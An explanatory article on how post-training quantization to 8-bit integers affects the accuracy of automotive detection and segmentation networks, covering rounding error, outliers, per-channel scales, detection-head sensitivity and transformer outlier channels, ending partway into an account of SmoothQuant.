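# Accuracy loss from post-training quantization in automotive vision models, and how it is reduced

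## What is quantization, and why do vehicles use it?

Quantization replaces the floating-point numbers in a neural network with numbers from a small fixed set, usually 8-bit integers. Developers train the networks that detect road users and lanes in 32-bit or 16-bit floating point, then usually quantize them because the car's chip runs 8-bit arithmetic faster and on less power. Quantizing a trained network without retraining it is called post-training quantization (PTQ). The quantized network only approximates the original. The loss in accuracy can be negligible or can make the network useless, depending on the network and how the engineers chose the new set of numbers.

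### What a perception network computes

A perception network takes images from the car's cameras, sometimes with lidar or radar returns, and produces a description of the road for the driving software. 2D object detection produces a set of rectangles in the image, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. 3D detection gives each object a position in metres, a size, a heading and often a speed. Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, or to every cell of a map, to mark the lanes or the drivable area.

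*MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic et al., 2025) describes an industry benchmark for automotive chips whose driving models give a reasonable picture of what runs in cars. SSD (14 million parameters) does 2D detection and DeepLabv3+ (40 million) does segmentation, each on a single 3840×2160 image from a forward camera. BEVFormer-tiny (45 million) merges six camera images into a bird's-eye-view (BEV) map of the road and detects objects in 3D. UniAD (85 million) uses BEVFormer as its first stage and adds prediction and planning.

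Automotive vision models are long chains of layers, and most of the computation in a layer is multiplication and addition. Most of the parameters fixed by training are weights. The values that a layer computes for each image are called activations. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, typically 3×3, across the image or the previous layer's output. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. Each set of weights produces one map, called a channel, and a layer may have hundreds of channels.

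SSD and DeepLabv3+ are convolutional. BEVFormer is partly a transformer, a network that relies on attention. In standard attention, each element, such as a patch of the image or a cell of the BEV map, yields three vectors called a query, a key and a value. The layer multiplies each query by every key, turns the scores into positive fractions that sum to one, and outputs the average of the values weighted by those fractions. Both operands in these multiplications are activations, so they change with every image.

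Mean average precision (mAP) is the usual measure of detection accuracy. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the network reports. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over the classes. A 2D detection counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a labelled box is high enough. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore that many bird's-eye-view (BEV) papers use, instead matches 3D detections to labelled objects by the distance between their centres on the ground, and averages the average precision over thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

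The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines that mAP with five error terms:

NDS = (5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))) / 10

The errors are in position, size, heading, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked. If mAP falls by two points and nothing else changes, NDS falls by one. NDS can also fall while mAP stays the same if the network's speed estimates get worse.

The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, divide the number of pixels assigned to that class in both the network's output and the label by the number assigned to it in at least one of them. The mIoU is the average of these ratios over all classes, so thin lane markings count as much as the road surface.

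### From real numbers to integers

A 32-bit floating-point number (FP32) consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers are tiny near zero and grow with the size of the number. An 8-bit integer (INT8) has 256 possible values at equal distances. Uniform quantization connects the two with a scale s, which is the step size, and a zero-point z, which is the integer that stands for zero:

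q = clamp(round(x / s) + z, qmin, qmax)

x̂ = s (q − z)

Here x is the original value, q is the integer that the chip stores, and x̂ is the real value that the integer represents. The clamp function replaces anything below qmin or above qmax with that limit. For signed INT8, the limits are −128 and 127. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial from Qualcomm, explains that the zero-point must be an integer so that real zero can be represented without error. Networks pad the borders of images with zeros, and the common ReLU function turns every negative activation into zero, so an error in representing zero would affect values throughout the network.

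Suppose the values in a layer lie between −2.54 and 2.54. Symmetric quantization sets z to 0 and divides the largest magnitude by 127, which gives a step of 0.02. The value 0.337 is 16.85 steps, which rounds to 17 steps, or 0.34. If the layer also contained a single value of 25.4, the range would have to extend to ±25.4, and the step would grow to 0.2. The value 0.337 would then round to 2 steps, or 0.40, which increases its error from 0.003 to 0.063, and a value of 0.08 would round to zero. The number of levels available for values between −2.54 and 2.54 would fall from 255 to 27.

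An outlier is a rare value far larger than the rest. Increasing the step to cover it adds rounding error to the ordinary values, up to half a step each. If the step stays at 0.02, the ordinary values keep their precision, but the clamp reduces the outlier to 2.54, which gives it a clipping error of 22.86. A smaller step therefore reduces rounding error but increases clipping error, and the bit width limits how far both can be reduced together.

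Neither choice is right for every layer. Clipping the outlier adds a squared error of about 523, while the coarser step adds an average of 0.0033 to each ordinary value. Of these two settings, clipping therefore gives the lower total error only if the layer holds more than about 158,000 ordinary values for each such outlier. Layers that process camera images often hold millions of values, so either setting can give the lower error, depending on the number of outliers. Squared error is also only a proxy for accuracy, since a large activation may be the one that signals a pedestrian. Calibration, which means running sample inputs through the network to choose the range, has to balance the two kinds of error for every layer.

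The example used 127 steps on each side of zero, although signed INT8 reaches down to −128. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* also leaves −128 unused for weights. Other symmetric quantizers keep the extra negative value and may clip the largest positive one. This matters little at 8 bits, but Colbert, Dash and colleagues (2026) found that it causes non-trivial error when only a few bits are available.

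### Choices within the scheme

Symmetric quantization leaves integer levels unused when the data range is not centered on zero. If activations run from −1.0 to 4.1, a symmetric signed grid needs a step of 0.032 and never uses the integers below −31. Asymmetric quantization can shift the zero-point z, so an unsigned grid from 0 to 255 covers the same range with a step of 0.02 and z = 50.

The flexibility has a price in arithmetic. When weights W and activations x, both already integers, each have a zero-point, their product expands to

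(W − z_w)(x − z_x) = Wx − z_w·x − z_x·W + z_w·z_x

The last two terms contain only weights and constants, so the conversion software can compute them in advance and fold them into the layer's bias (a constant that the layer adds to each sum). The term z_w·x changes with every image, and Nagel and colleagues compare the extra computation it requires to that of adding a channel. Engineers therefore commonly quantize activations asymmetrically but weights symmetrically, which sets z_w to zero and removes the term.

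Another choice is how many values share a scale. Per-tensor quantization uses one scale for a whole array of weights or activations. Per-channel quantization gives each channel its own scale, which helps when the weights in some channels are much larger than in others. Using a separate scale for each output channel of a weight array adds little computation, because every product in a sum has the same weight scale and the chip can apply it once at the end. Separate scales for the channels of the incoming activations would differ from product to product, so the chip would have to rescale inside the sum. The usual arrangement is therefore per-channel weights and per-tensor activations, though Nagel and colleagues warned in 2021 that some commercial hardware did not support per-channel weights.

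The extra scales take little memory in practice. *Integer Quantization* (2026), a blog tutorial by an engineer who works on fixed-point hardware, gives a figure of 10 effective bits per value instead of 8 for channels of only 16 values. A 3×3 convolution over 256 input channels has 2,304 weights per output channel, so by the same calculation the scales add about a hundredth of a bit per weight.

Weights are known before the car drives, but activations depend on the scene. Static quantization fixes the activation ranges beforehand using a calibration set, which *Integer Quantization* puts at 300 to 500 samples. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, used 256 random frames from a driving simulator. Dynamic quantization measures the range for each input while the network runs, so it adapts to the scene but adds work at every layer. Integer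 hardware mostly uses static ranges.

### One layer in integer arithmetic

A small example can illustrate the arithmetic in a quantized layer. Suppose three activations are 0.337, 1.20 and −0.50. With a scale of 0.02, they become the integers 17, 60 and −25. Suppose the weights are 0.50, −0.25 and 0.10. With a scale of 0.005, they become 100, −50 and 20. Both sets use symmetric quantization, so the calculation needs no zero-points.

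The chip multiplies the 8-bit integers in pairs, which gives 1,700, −3,000 and −500, and adds the products in a register called an accumulator. One unit in the accumulator represents 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001, so a bias of 0.40 is added as 4,000. The total is 2,200, or 0.22, compared with 0.2185 in floating-point arithmetic.

The accumulator has to be wider than its inputs, typically 32 bits. A single product can reach 16,129, so a 16-bit accumulator could overflow when the third product is added. A 32-bit accumulator can hold the sum of more than 130,000 products, and the 3×3 convolution over 256 channels adds up 2,304.

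The next layer also takes 8-bit inputs, with their own scale, say 0.03. The chip multiplies the accumulator by the ratio of the scales, 0.0001 / 0.03 = 1/300, gets 7.33, and rounds it to 7, which represents 0.21. Each layer therefore adds its own rounding error to the errors from earlier layers. The ratio is rarely a whole number, so chips approximate it with an integer multiplication followed by a bit shift. Shin (2026) notes in *Is INT8 Portable?* that the 32-bit sum is exact regardless of the order of addition, but chip designers have some freedom in how they implement the rescaling, so two chips can produce different outputs from the same quantized network.

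### Time, memory and power in a car

The first constraint is speed, because a vehicle's vision model has to keep up with real-time driving. Shojaei and colleagues timed the reference versions of their models on a V100, a data-centre GPU. They found that 99.9% of runs finished within 100 milliseconds for BEVFormer-tiny, 592 for SSD and 1,728 for DeepLabv3+. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 16 metres in 592 milliseconds. The researchers judge SSD and DeepLabv3+, which are small and old by current standards, to be 10 to 100 times too slow for driving at the image size tested.

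Quantizing a network from 32 to 8 bits cuts the memory for its weights and activations to a quarter. If the network already runs in 16 bits, the memory is halved. BEVFormer-tiny's weights shrink from about 180 megabytes in FP32 to 45 in INT8. Activations can take up more memory than weights. A layer with 64 channels at half the resolution of an 8-megapixel camera outputs 133 million values, or 531 megabytes in FP32. A chip that moves 273 gigabytes per second needs 1.9 milliseconds to write them to memory once, compared with 0.5 milliseconds in INT8, and a network has dozens of layers.

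Integer arithmetic itself is also more efficient. *Integer Quantization* cites figures that Mark Horowitz of Stanford published in 2014, showing that 8-bit integer addition used a thirtieth of the energy of FP32 addition, and 8-bit integer multiplication an eighteenth of the energy of FP32 multiplication. Those figures are for 45-nanometre circuits, which are long out of date, so the ratios on a current chip will differ. Nagel and colleagues estimate that quantization reduces the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16.

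Measured gains are smaller. *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (Krishnamoorthi, 2018) reported that quantized networks ran two to three times as fast as floating-point ones on ordinary processors. Quantization can even slow a network down. Shin timed the same INT8 network at 2.11 times the speed of FP32 on one processor, but found it 1.76 times slower than FP32 on another that lacked a suitable instruction. Ji and colleagues cut the latency of complete driving networks more than sixfold and the energy per frame to about a fifth, but they also removed parts of the networks and optimized the software, so quantization accounts for only some of that gain.

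Chip makers have designed their chips for low-precision arithmetic. They advertise throughput in TOPS (trillions of operations per second), and often count 8-bit integer operations. The table gives peak figures for chips current in 2025 and 2026. The figures come from NVIDIA (2025), Mobileye's *EyeQ* product page, Horizon Robotics, Schott's *Why scalable high-performance SoCs are the future of autonomous vehicles* (2025) for Texas Instruments, and Flaherty's *Rivian develops its own silicon for self-driving* for the carmaker Rivian.

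| Chip | Peak throughput | Remarks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA DRIVE AGX Thor | 1,000 INT8 TOPS | also 2,000 trillion operations per second in FP4 | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA DRIVE AGX Orin | 254 INT8 TOPS | Thor's predecessor | NVIDIA |
| Mobileye EyeQ6 High | 34 INT8 TOPS | two to four per car in the more automated systems | Mobileye |
| Mobileye EyeQ6 Lite | 5 INT8 TOPS | front-camera driver assistance | Mobileye |
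| Rivian RAP1 | 800 INT8 TOPS | two per vehicle computer | Flaherty |
| Texas Instruments TDA5 family | 10 to 1,200 TOPS | up to conditional automation (Level 3) | Schott |
| Horizon Journey 6 family | 10 to 560 TOPS | assumes half sparsity | Horizon Robotics |

These numbers can't be used to rank the chips, because some of them count multiplications by zero that the chip skips, a feature called sparsity. Popular Science's *Rivian announces AI chip in move towards self-driving future* gives 1,600 "sparse" TOPS for Rivian's two-chip computer, so the 800 per chip presumably includes sparsity too. Peak throughput is also a poor predictor of speed. Mobileye, which makes the EyeQ6 High, reports in its *Benchmark Comparison* that the 34-TOPS chip classifies an image with the ResNet-50 network in 0.5 milliseconds, while a 275-TOPS Orin module from NVIDIA's Jetson line takes 0.64. For a small vision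 transformer, it reports 0.564 milliseconds on the EyeQ6 High in INT8 and 1.48 on an Orin in FP16, though some of that gap may come from the number format.

Power is the tightest limit for many carmakers, because the car has to supply it and remove the heat. Automotive chips draw tens to hundreds of watts, according to Shojaei and colleagues, more than a phone and less than a large server. NVIDIA specifies 350 watts for the whole Thor developer kit. Electronic Specifier's *TI shifts towards autonomous vehicles with expanded portfolio* reports more than 24 TOPS per watt for the TDA5 family. If that held at full load, the largest version would need about 50 watts for its 1,200 TOPS.

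Some hardware requires developers to quantize. Mobileye designed the EyeQ6 High for INT8 computation. Qualcomm's *Quantized vs Non-Quantized Models*, part of the manual for its general-purpose development kit, lists one accelerator runtime, AIP, that accepts only quantized networks. NVIDIA's Thor, by contrast, supports floating point at 32, 16, 8 and 4 bits as well as INT8. NVIDIA also offers 4-bit integer weights and block-wise scaling for Thor. Block-wise scaling gives each small block of values its own scale, so an outlier reduces precision only within its own block.

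### Two ways to get a quantized network

Post-training quantization converts a trained network to lower precision without retraining it on labelled data. It needs at most a small set of sample inputs to set the activation ranges, and it may adjust the weights slightly to compensate for rounding. Nagel and colleagues call it a push-button approach and found it sufficient in most cases to bring 8-bit networks close to floating-point accuracy. The MLPerf benchmark allows only this method in the division that compares chips on equal terms. A quantized SSD or DeepLabv3+ must keep 99.9% of the reference accuracy there. The best SSD in the benchmark's paper has an mAP of 0.7141, so it could lose no more than 0.0007. BEVFormer and UniAD must keep 99%, because public results that mixed INT8 with FP16 had fallen short of 99.9%.

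Quantization-aware training (QAT) trains or fine-tunes the network while simulating the rounding caused by quantization, so that the weights adjust to it. The simulation rounds each value to the integer grid and converts it back to floating point, which the training hardware still uses for its calculations. QAT needs labelled data, training software and computing time, which a supplier that receives only the finished network may not have. However, it usually recovers more accuracy than post-training quantization (PTQ), especially below 8 bits. In Krishnamoorthi's tests on image classifiers, 8-bit networks came within 2% of floating-point accuracy after PTQ and within 1% after QAT.

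## Why does a convolutional network lose accuracy at lower precision?

The 2% figure in Krishnamoorthi's *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* holds only if every output channel has its own weight scale. With a single scale per layer, the compact image classifiers MobileNetV1 and MobileNetV2 fell from about 71% accuracy to 0.1%, no better than guessing among the 1,000 classes. ResNet-50, a larger classifier, lost 0.2 points. All three used 8-bit weights and activations, so the bit width can't explain the difference. The loss depends on how large the rounding errors are compared with the values they affect, and on whether the errors cancel out on the way to the output.

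### Rounding as noise

A value that falls at random between two levels of the integer grid is equally likely to lie anywhere within half a step of the nearest one. Its rounding error n is then uniform between −s/2 and s/2. The average error is zero, and the average squared error is

E[n²] = (1/s) ∫ n² dn = s²/12

with the integral running from −s/2 to s/2. This is where the 0.0033 per ordinary value in the earlier outlier example came from: the step was 0.2, and 0.2²/12 = 0.0033.

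Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Quantization-Friendly Separable Convolution for MobileNets*, compare this noise with the signal. Their measure is the signal-to-quantization-noise ratio (SQNR), the average squared value divided by the average squared error, in decibels. For 8 bits, it works out as

SQNR = 58.9 − 10 log₁₀(range² / E[x²])

Suppose the values have a standard deviation of 1 and a range of ±4. The SQNR is 41 dB, so the signal has about 12,000 times the power of the noise. If one outlier stretches the range to ±40, the SQNR drops to 21 dB, and the signal has only about 120 times the power of the noise.

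The formula assumes that the values are large compared with the step and spread over many levels. It fails for a channel whose weights are all smaller than half a step, because they all round to zero and each error is as large as the weight itself. It also fails for clipped values, because clipping always moves them towards zero. "Noise" is only a loose description of the error in weights, because the conversion software rounds each weight once and the error is then the same for every image.

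### From one layer to the next

A layer multiplies weights by activations, and both carry errors:

(w + n_w)(a + n_a) ≈ wa + w·n_a + a·n_w

The product of the two errors is small enough to ignore. Lin, Talathi and Annapureddy (2015), in *Fixed Point Quantization of Deep Convolutional Networks*, extended this to a whole network on the assumption that the errors are independent:

1/γ_out = 1/γ₁ + 1/γ₂ + … + 1/γ_n

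Each γ is the ratio of signal power to noise power for one set of rounded values. The sets are the input image, each layer's weights, and each layer's activations. An error in the first layer therefore counts as much as an error in the last.

In a network with 100 such sets at 40 dB each, the output has an SQNR of 20 dB, which means a typical error of 10% of the signal. If one set drops to 15 dB, the output falls to about 14 dB and the typical error doubles to 20%. One badly quantized layer can therefore add more error than all the others combined, while doubling the depth of the network lowers the output SQNR by only 3 dB. In theory, an extra bit per value raises the SQNR by 6 dB for uniformly distributed values. Lin and colleagues measured only 2 to 4 dB per bit for the weights and activations of a real network, so one extra bit may not quite offset a doubling in depth.

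The ReLU function limits this analysis. Small errors on clearly negative values disappear because ReLU sets those values to zero. Once errors are large enough to change a value's sign, ReLU passes some values it should have blocked and blocks others it should have passed, and the formula becomes increasingly inaccurate. No established formula converts SQNR into accuracy either, so SQNR helps engineers find the weak layer, but they still have to test the network.

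### Two channels sharing one scale

In the MobileNets, most of the accuracy loss came from quantizing the weights. When Krishnamoorthi quantized only the activations, MobileNetV1's accuracy fell from 70.9% to 70.8%. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly in his tests with both weights and activations in 8 bits.

| Network | Floating point | One weight scale per layer | One weight scale per channel |
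|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | 70.9 | 0.1 | 70.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9 | 0.1 | 69.7 |
| NASNet-Mobile | 74.0 | 72.2 | 74.0 |
| ResNet-50 (v1) | 75.2 | 75.0 | 75.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 |

Suppose that in one convolutional layer, the weights in channel A reach ±12.7, while channel B has the three weights 0.12, 0.04 and −0.03. A shared 8-bit scale needs a step of 0.1 to cover channel A, so channel B's weights round to 0.1, 0 and 0. If the inputs are 2, 3 and 1, channel B should output 0.33 but outputs 0.20. With its own scale, channel B would output 0.329, and channel A would keep the same precision because it has 255 levels in either case.

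Such differences between channels often come from batch normalization, an operation that standardizes each channel's output and then applies a learned scale γ and offset β:

y = γ(x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

The mean μ and variance σ² are fixed after training, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Conversion software usually removes the operation by multiplying the channel's weights by γ/√(σ² + ε) and adjusting the bias, which is called folding. Folding saves computation without changing the network's floating-point output, but a channel with a small variance ends up with much larger weights than its neighbours.

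Sheng and colleagues found an extreme version of this in MobileNetV1. In its first depthwise layer, 6 of the 32 channels had zero variance because they output only zeros. With ε at 0.001, folding multiplied their weights by about 32γ, and these enlarged weights set the quantization step for the channels that did carry information. When they replaced each zero variance with the average variance of the layer's other channels, without retraining, 8-bit accuracy rose from 1.80% to 45.73%. They changed nothing else, so this is good evidence that the dead channels caused much of the accuracy loss.

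Depthwise convolutions make the problem more likely. A standard convolution combines all input channels in every output channel, which is why each output in the earlier 3×3 example used 2,304 weights. A depthwise convolution filters each channel separately with only nine weights, and a later 1×1 convolution mixes the channels. Compact networks use this design because it requires much less computation. But if a channel receives only zeros, the other channels contribute nothing to its output, and with only nine weights there is less averaging to even out differences in range.

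The role of ReLU6, a version of ReLU that caps activations at 6, is less clear. Krishnamoorthi credits it with keeping activation ranges small. Sheng and colleagues say it distorts the signal in early layers. After they removed batch normalization and ReLU6 from the depthwise layers and retrained, accuracy was 61.50%, and using plain ReLU in the remaining layers raised it to 67.80%. But in *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues, 2019), replacing ReLU6 with ReLU in a trained MobileNetV2 left its 8-bit accuracy at 0.1%. ReLU6 is probably a secondary cause, visible only once the problem with weight ranges is fixed.

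### Shifts in a layer's mean output

In the example above, rounding changed channel B's weights by −0.02, −0.04 and +0.03. If 2, 3 and 1 are the average inputs, the output is too low by 0.13 on average, across all images. In general, the shift is

E[ŷ] − E[y] = ΔW · E[x]

where ΔW is the error in the weights. If the inputs averaged zero, there would be no shift. But activations that have passed through ReLU are never negative, so their averages are usually positive. A shift also does more damage than random noise of the same size. Averaging over neighbouring positions in the image shrinks random errors and leaves a shift as it was.

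Depthwise layers are again the most exposed, since the rounding errors of nine weights are less likely to cancel than those of 2,304. In 2019 tests by Nagel and colleagues, correcting the mean shifts alone raised MobileNetV2's accuracy from 0.12% to 52.02%. They also showed that a mean shift can reduce accuracy without any rounding. Clipping the weights of the floating-point network at ±15 lowered accuracy by 4.66 points, and correcting the means recovered all but 0.57 points of that loss.

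### Compact networks today

MobileNets now rarely suffer a complete collapse in accuracy, because common tools use a separate weight scale for each channel. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) examined files from the TensorFlow 2.20 converter and found one scale per output channel. Correcting the weights can also prevent the collapse when each layer has a single scale. With such corrections, MobileNetV2 reached 70.99% accuracy in the 2021 tutorial by Nagel and colleagues, compared with 71.72% in floating point.

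Compact networks remain more sensitive to quantization than large ones. *Regularized coordinate minimization for nonconvex composite optimization* (2026) found this for MobileNetV2 even with per-channel weights. In *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator* (2026), ResNet18 and EfficientNet-Lite lost a moderate amount of accuracy at 8 bits and usually recovered it with light corrections, while MobileNetV3 and the hybrid network FastViT needed stronger corrections.

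The same failure can also occur in newer networks. *Accuracy Degradation After Quantization*, a support page from the chip maker Sunplus, describes an 8-bit version of the detector RTMDet-s that produced nonsense, while YOLOv10-N kept some of its accuracy. Weight ranges reached about 200 in RTMDet-s, compared with 20 in YOLOv10-N, and one depthwise layer in RTMDet-s had two channels with large outliers.

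### From a shifted score to a missed object

An image classifier outputs one score per class and picks the highest. If "truck" scores 7.1 and "bus" 5.8, quantization errors change the answer only if they close the gap of 1.3. Quantization preserves such rankings well. *Achieving Near-Zero-Overhead Multi-Model Hierarchical Classification in Real-Time Detection Pipelines* (2026) measured how often each of two classifiers scored a random positive example above a random negative one. From floating point to INT8, the rate fell from 98.6% to 98.4% for one classifier and from 98.3% to 97.8% for the other, although both had gone through quantization-aware training.

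A detector compares each score with a fixed threshold. Suppose a distant pedestrian has a confidence of 0.31 and the driving software ignores anything below 0.30. The network computes that confidence by converting a raw score of −0.80 to a number between 0 and 1. If the final layer multiplies channel B by 0.8, the shift of −0.13 caused by rounding three weights lowers the raw score to −0.90 and the confidence to 0.29, so the software ignores the pedestrian.

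If quantization lowered the confidence of every detection without changing their order, a car with a fixed confidence threshold would lose objects, but mAP, the usual accuracy score, would stay the same because it depends on that order. Small shifts in the boxes can also leave extra ones. Many detectors delete a box if it overlaps a more confident one by more than a set amount, so a duplicate survives if a shift brings its overlap slightly below that limit.

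Box coordinates are continuous, so every error in them moves the box. If the boxes around a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and a car 200 pixels wide both shift sideways by 4 pixels, the IoU with the correct box falls to 0.67 for the pedestrian and 0.96 for the car. The COCO benchmark, a standard test on everyday photographs, averages mAP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The pedestrian would count as found at four of them and the car at all ten. An error of this size is plausible if a network outputs absolute positions in 8 bits, because the positions it can represent across a 3840-pixel-wide image are then 15 pixels apart.

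A network can also lose accuracy when coordinates and confidences share one scale. In *CucumberVision at the Edge*, Kaur, Singh and colleagues (2026) quantized YOLO26n, a detector they use to measure cucumbers in a greenhouse. Its output is a single array that holds coordinates from 0 to 640 and confidences from 0 to 1. Calibration gave the array a step of 7.71, so a confidence of 0.85 rounded to zero and the network detected nothing in any image. No choice of range would have helped, because a confidence of 0.85 rounds to zero unless the step is below 1.7, and covering 640 pixels with 255 steps requires a step of at least 2.5. The researchers left the output layers in floating point, which restored detection but reduced the speed-up from 2.43 to 1.37 times. Using separate scales for coordinates and confidences would also solve the problem.

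Segmentation is closer to classification because each pixel takes the class with the highest score. Errors mostly matter at boundaries, where two classes score almost equally. If a lane marking 4 pixels wide loses one pixel on each side, its IoU falls to 0.5, while the IoU of the road surface barely changes.

These results do not establish a fixed order of difficulty among the tasks. In the 2019 tests, with one scale per layer, a segmenter built on MobileNetV2 fell from 72.94 to 41.40 mIoU and a detector built on it fell from 68.47 to 10.63 mAP. Both did better than the classifier, whose accuracy fell to chance. The comparison is rough because the networks had different training and different numbers of classes, but a large enough error in the shared layers will ruin accuracy on any task.

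Quantization errors that look harmless in single frames can interrupt tracking over time. *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking* (2026) reports on a network that follows people and objects in a warehouse. With its image-processing layers in INT8, its overall tracking score rose slightly, from 47.0% to 47.8%, but the average time for which it followed a person without interruption fell from 60.0 to 12.3 seconds. The test covered only 100 seconds of one scene, but such interruptions would matter in a car, where a planner needs an unbroken track to predict where a pedestrian will walk.

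### Reg-PTQ and the sensitivity of box regression

Until 2024, most post-training quantization methods left the detection head in floating point. This is the part of a detector that performs regression, which means predicting continuous values such as coordinates. In *Reg-PTQ* (CVPR 2024), Ding, Feng and colleagues tried to explain why the head was so hard to quantize.

One experiment compared two four-layer networks of similar size, one trained to fit a quadratic curve and the other to classify iris flowers. When random noise was added to the weights, the curve-fitting network's output changed more. The scale with the smallest rounding error was the best one for the classifier, but not for the curve-fitting network. The curve-fitting network's weights also clustered around the centre of their range, so evenly spaced levels suited them poorly.

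This is weak evidence for a general law. The two networks were trained on different data and have outputs in different units, so their errors are hard to compare. The researchers' mathematical argument for the clustering describes which values a single weight is likely to take given the training data, not how the weights in a layer are distributed. Evidence from a real driving task partly supports the same conclusion. *Mixed Precision PointPillars for Efficient 3D Object Detection with TensorRT* (2026) describes converting a lidar detector to INT8 one layer at a time. The layer that predicts boxes was among the three most sensitive, but the other two were near the input.

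Reg-PTQ chose the scales by comparing the final boxes and class scores of the quantized and original detectors, as well as the outputs of individual layers. It excluded irrelevant boxes from this comparison, namely those with very low confidence or very little overlap between the two versions. It also spaced the quantization levels in the detection head logarithmically, which puts more of them where the weights cluster.

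On COCO, with 4-bit weights and activations, the detector RetinaNet scored 36.7 mAP with Reg-PTQ, compared with 37.4 before quantization and 34.2 with the best earlier method in the comparison. Faster R-CNN scored 36.7 with Reg-PTQ, compared with 38.5 before quantization and 33.7 with the best earlier method. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, Reg-PTQ's lead over QDrop, an earlier method with no special treatment of regression, shrank to between 0.1 and 0.4 points on these two detectors. Regression's sensitivity therefore seems to matter mainly at very low precision, though Ding and colleagues did not test 8-bit weights. They also left the last prediction layer in floating point, although they call the result fully quantized. They calculated their reported savings for Faster R-CNN, 7.6 times less computation and 5.4 times less storage, by counting operations and parameters, and did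 not time the detector on a chip.

Later studies supported judging a quantized detector by its final output, but mostly applied this idea in training. *Task-Specific Zero-shot Quantization-Aware Training for Object Detection* (2025) found that training on boxes and classes improved YOLO11 and Swin detectors at 6 and 8 bits. In *HQOD* (2024), a small 4-bit RetinaNet reached 31.4 mAP with ordinary quantization-aware training, compared with 31.7 in floating point. A loss designed to make classification and localization agree raised the 4-bit score to 32.5. Because this exceeds the floating-point score, the network probably gained from the new loss itself, and the result doesn't measure how well it handles rounding.

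*Q²* (2025) traced part of the accuracy loss to a point before the head, where YOLOv5 joins features from different layers. The joined channels had very different magnitudes, like the two channels in the example. Balancing them during training raised the mAP of a 4-bit version from 82.1% to 83.5% on PASCAL VOC.

### When 8 bits are nearly free

A network loses little accuracy at eight bits when it uses mainly standard convolutions, has a separate weight scale for each channel and has no extreme outliers in its activations. In 2021 tests by Nagel and colleagues, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.07% to 75.88%, and Inception-v3's rose by 0.3 points. A DeepLabV3 segmenter with a MobileNetV2 backbone lost 0.7 points of mIoU, or 0.5 with one scale per layer. Nagel and colleagues put the loss at no more than 0.7% for every model, but EfficientDet-D1 lost more than that in their own tests, falling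 from 40.08 mAP to 38.67 with per-channel scales and to 38.29 without them.

ResNet-50 kept 99.7% of its accuracy in these tests and EfficientDet-D1 kept 96.5%. Both would fail the MLPerf Automotive standard, which requires its convolutional models to keep 99.9%.

The margin disappears quickly below 8 bits. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, ResNet-50 still reached 75.43% accuracy, but EfficientDet-D1 dropped to 35.08 mAP. When each layer used a single scale, EfficientDet-D1 dropped to 0.31 mAP.

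Accuracy loss can depend as much on the vendor's software as on the network. Shin tested two vendors' tools on a detector with a convolutional backbone and a transformer, nominally using INT8 for the backbone and FP32 for the transformer in both cases. mAP went from 0.4377 to 0.4385 with one tool and fell from 0.4207 to 0.2653 with the other.

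## Why do transformer networks often lose more, and what repairs them?

The detector that Shin ran through two vendors' tools was DETR, which has a ResNet-50 backbone followed by a transformer. When Shin quantized the whole network to INT8, mAP fell from 0.4207 to 0.2402. PETR, a transformer that detects objects in 3D from several cameras, can lose a larger share of its mAP. Plain INT8 quantization reduced it by up to 58.2%, according to *Q-PETR*, an earlier version of *FQ-PETR* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2025). But *GLF-Q* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Swin-S, a transformer that classifies images, lost only 0.15 points of accuracy when quantized to 8 bits, about as little as ResNet-50 loses.

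Quantizing a transformer's activations usually reduces accuracy more than quantizing its weights. Attention scores and the outputs of layer normalization, softmax and the GELU function all fit badly on an evenly spaced grid. How badly they fit varies a lot between networks.

### Outlier channels after layer normalization

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a vector, typically with a few hundred channels. Layer normalization rescales this vector, usually just before an attention layer or a fully connected layer:

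LN(x) = γ(x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Layer normalization has a formula like the one for batch normalization, but μ and σ² are the mean and variance over the channels of a single patch. They change with every image, so conversion software can't fold them into the weights. Layer normalization also doesn't even out the channels, because it divides them all by the same number. A channel 100 times larger than its neighbours stays 100 times larger, and the learned factor γ can widen the gap.

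In *SmoothQuant*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) found that such outliers in language models were about 100 times larger than most activations and stayed in the same few channels for every token (the equivalent of an image patch). If the largest value in channel i is m_i and the largest in the whole array is m, an 8-bit scale shared by the whole array leaves channel i about 2⁸ × m_i / m levels, which is two or three for an ordinary channel.

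In a model with 66 billion parameters, a single INT8 scale for each activation array cut average accuracy on four language tasks from 69.5% to 33.1%. A separate scale for each token didn't help (32.9%), because every token contains the outlier channels. A separate scale for each channel brought accuracy back to 69.4%, but only in simulation, because integer hardware can't apply such scales efficiently.

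These numbers don't apply directly to driving models. Xiao and colleagues say that systematic outliers emerge in language models above 6.7 billion parameters, and the largest driving model in the MLPerf benchmark has 85 million. Vision transformers have a milder form of this pattern. The survey *Model Quantization and Hardware Acceleration for Vision Transformers* (2024) describes severe variation between channels after layer normalization.

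### Moving the range into the weights

SmoothQuant gets most of the benefit of per-channel scales without using them. It divides each activation channel by a factor s_j and multiplies the weights that meet this channel by the same factor:

Y = XW = (X · diag(s)⁻¹)(diag(s) · W)

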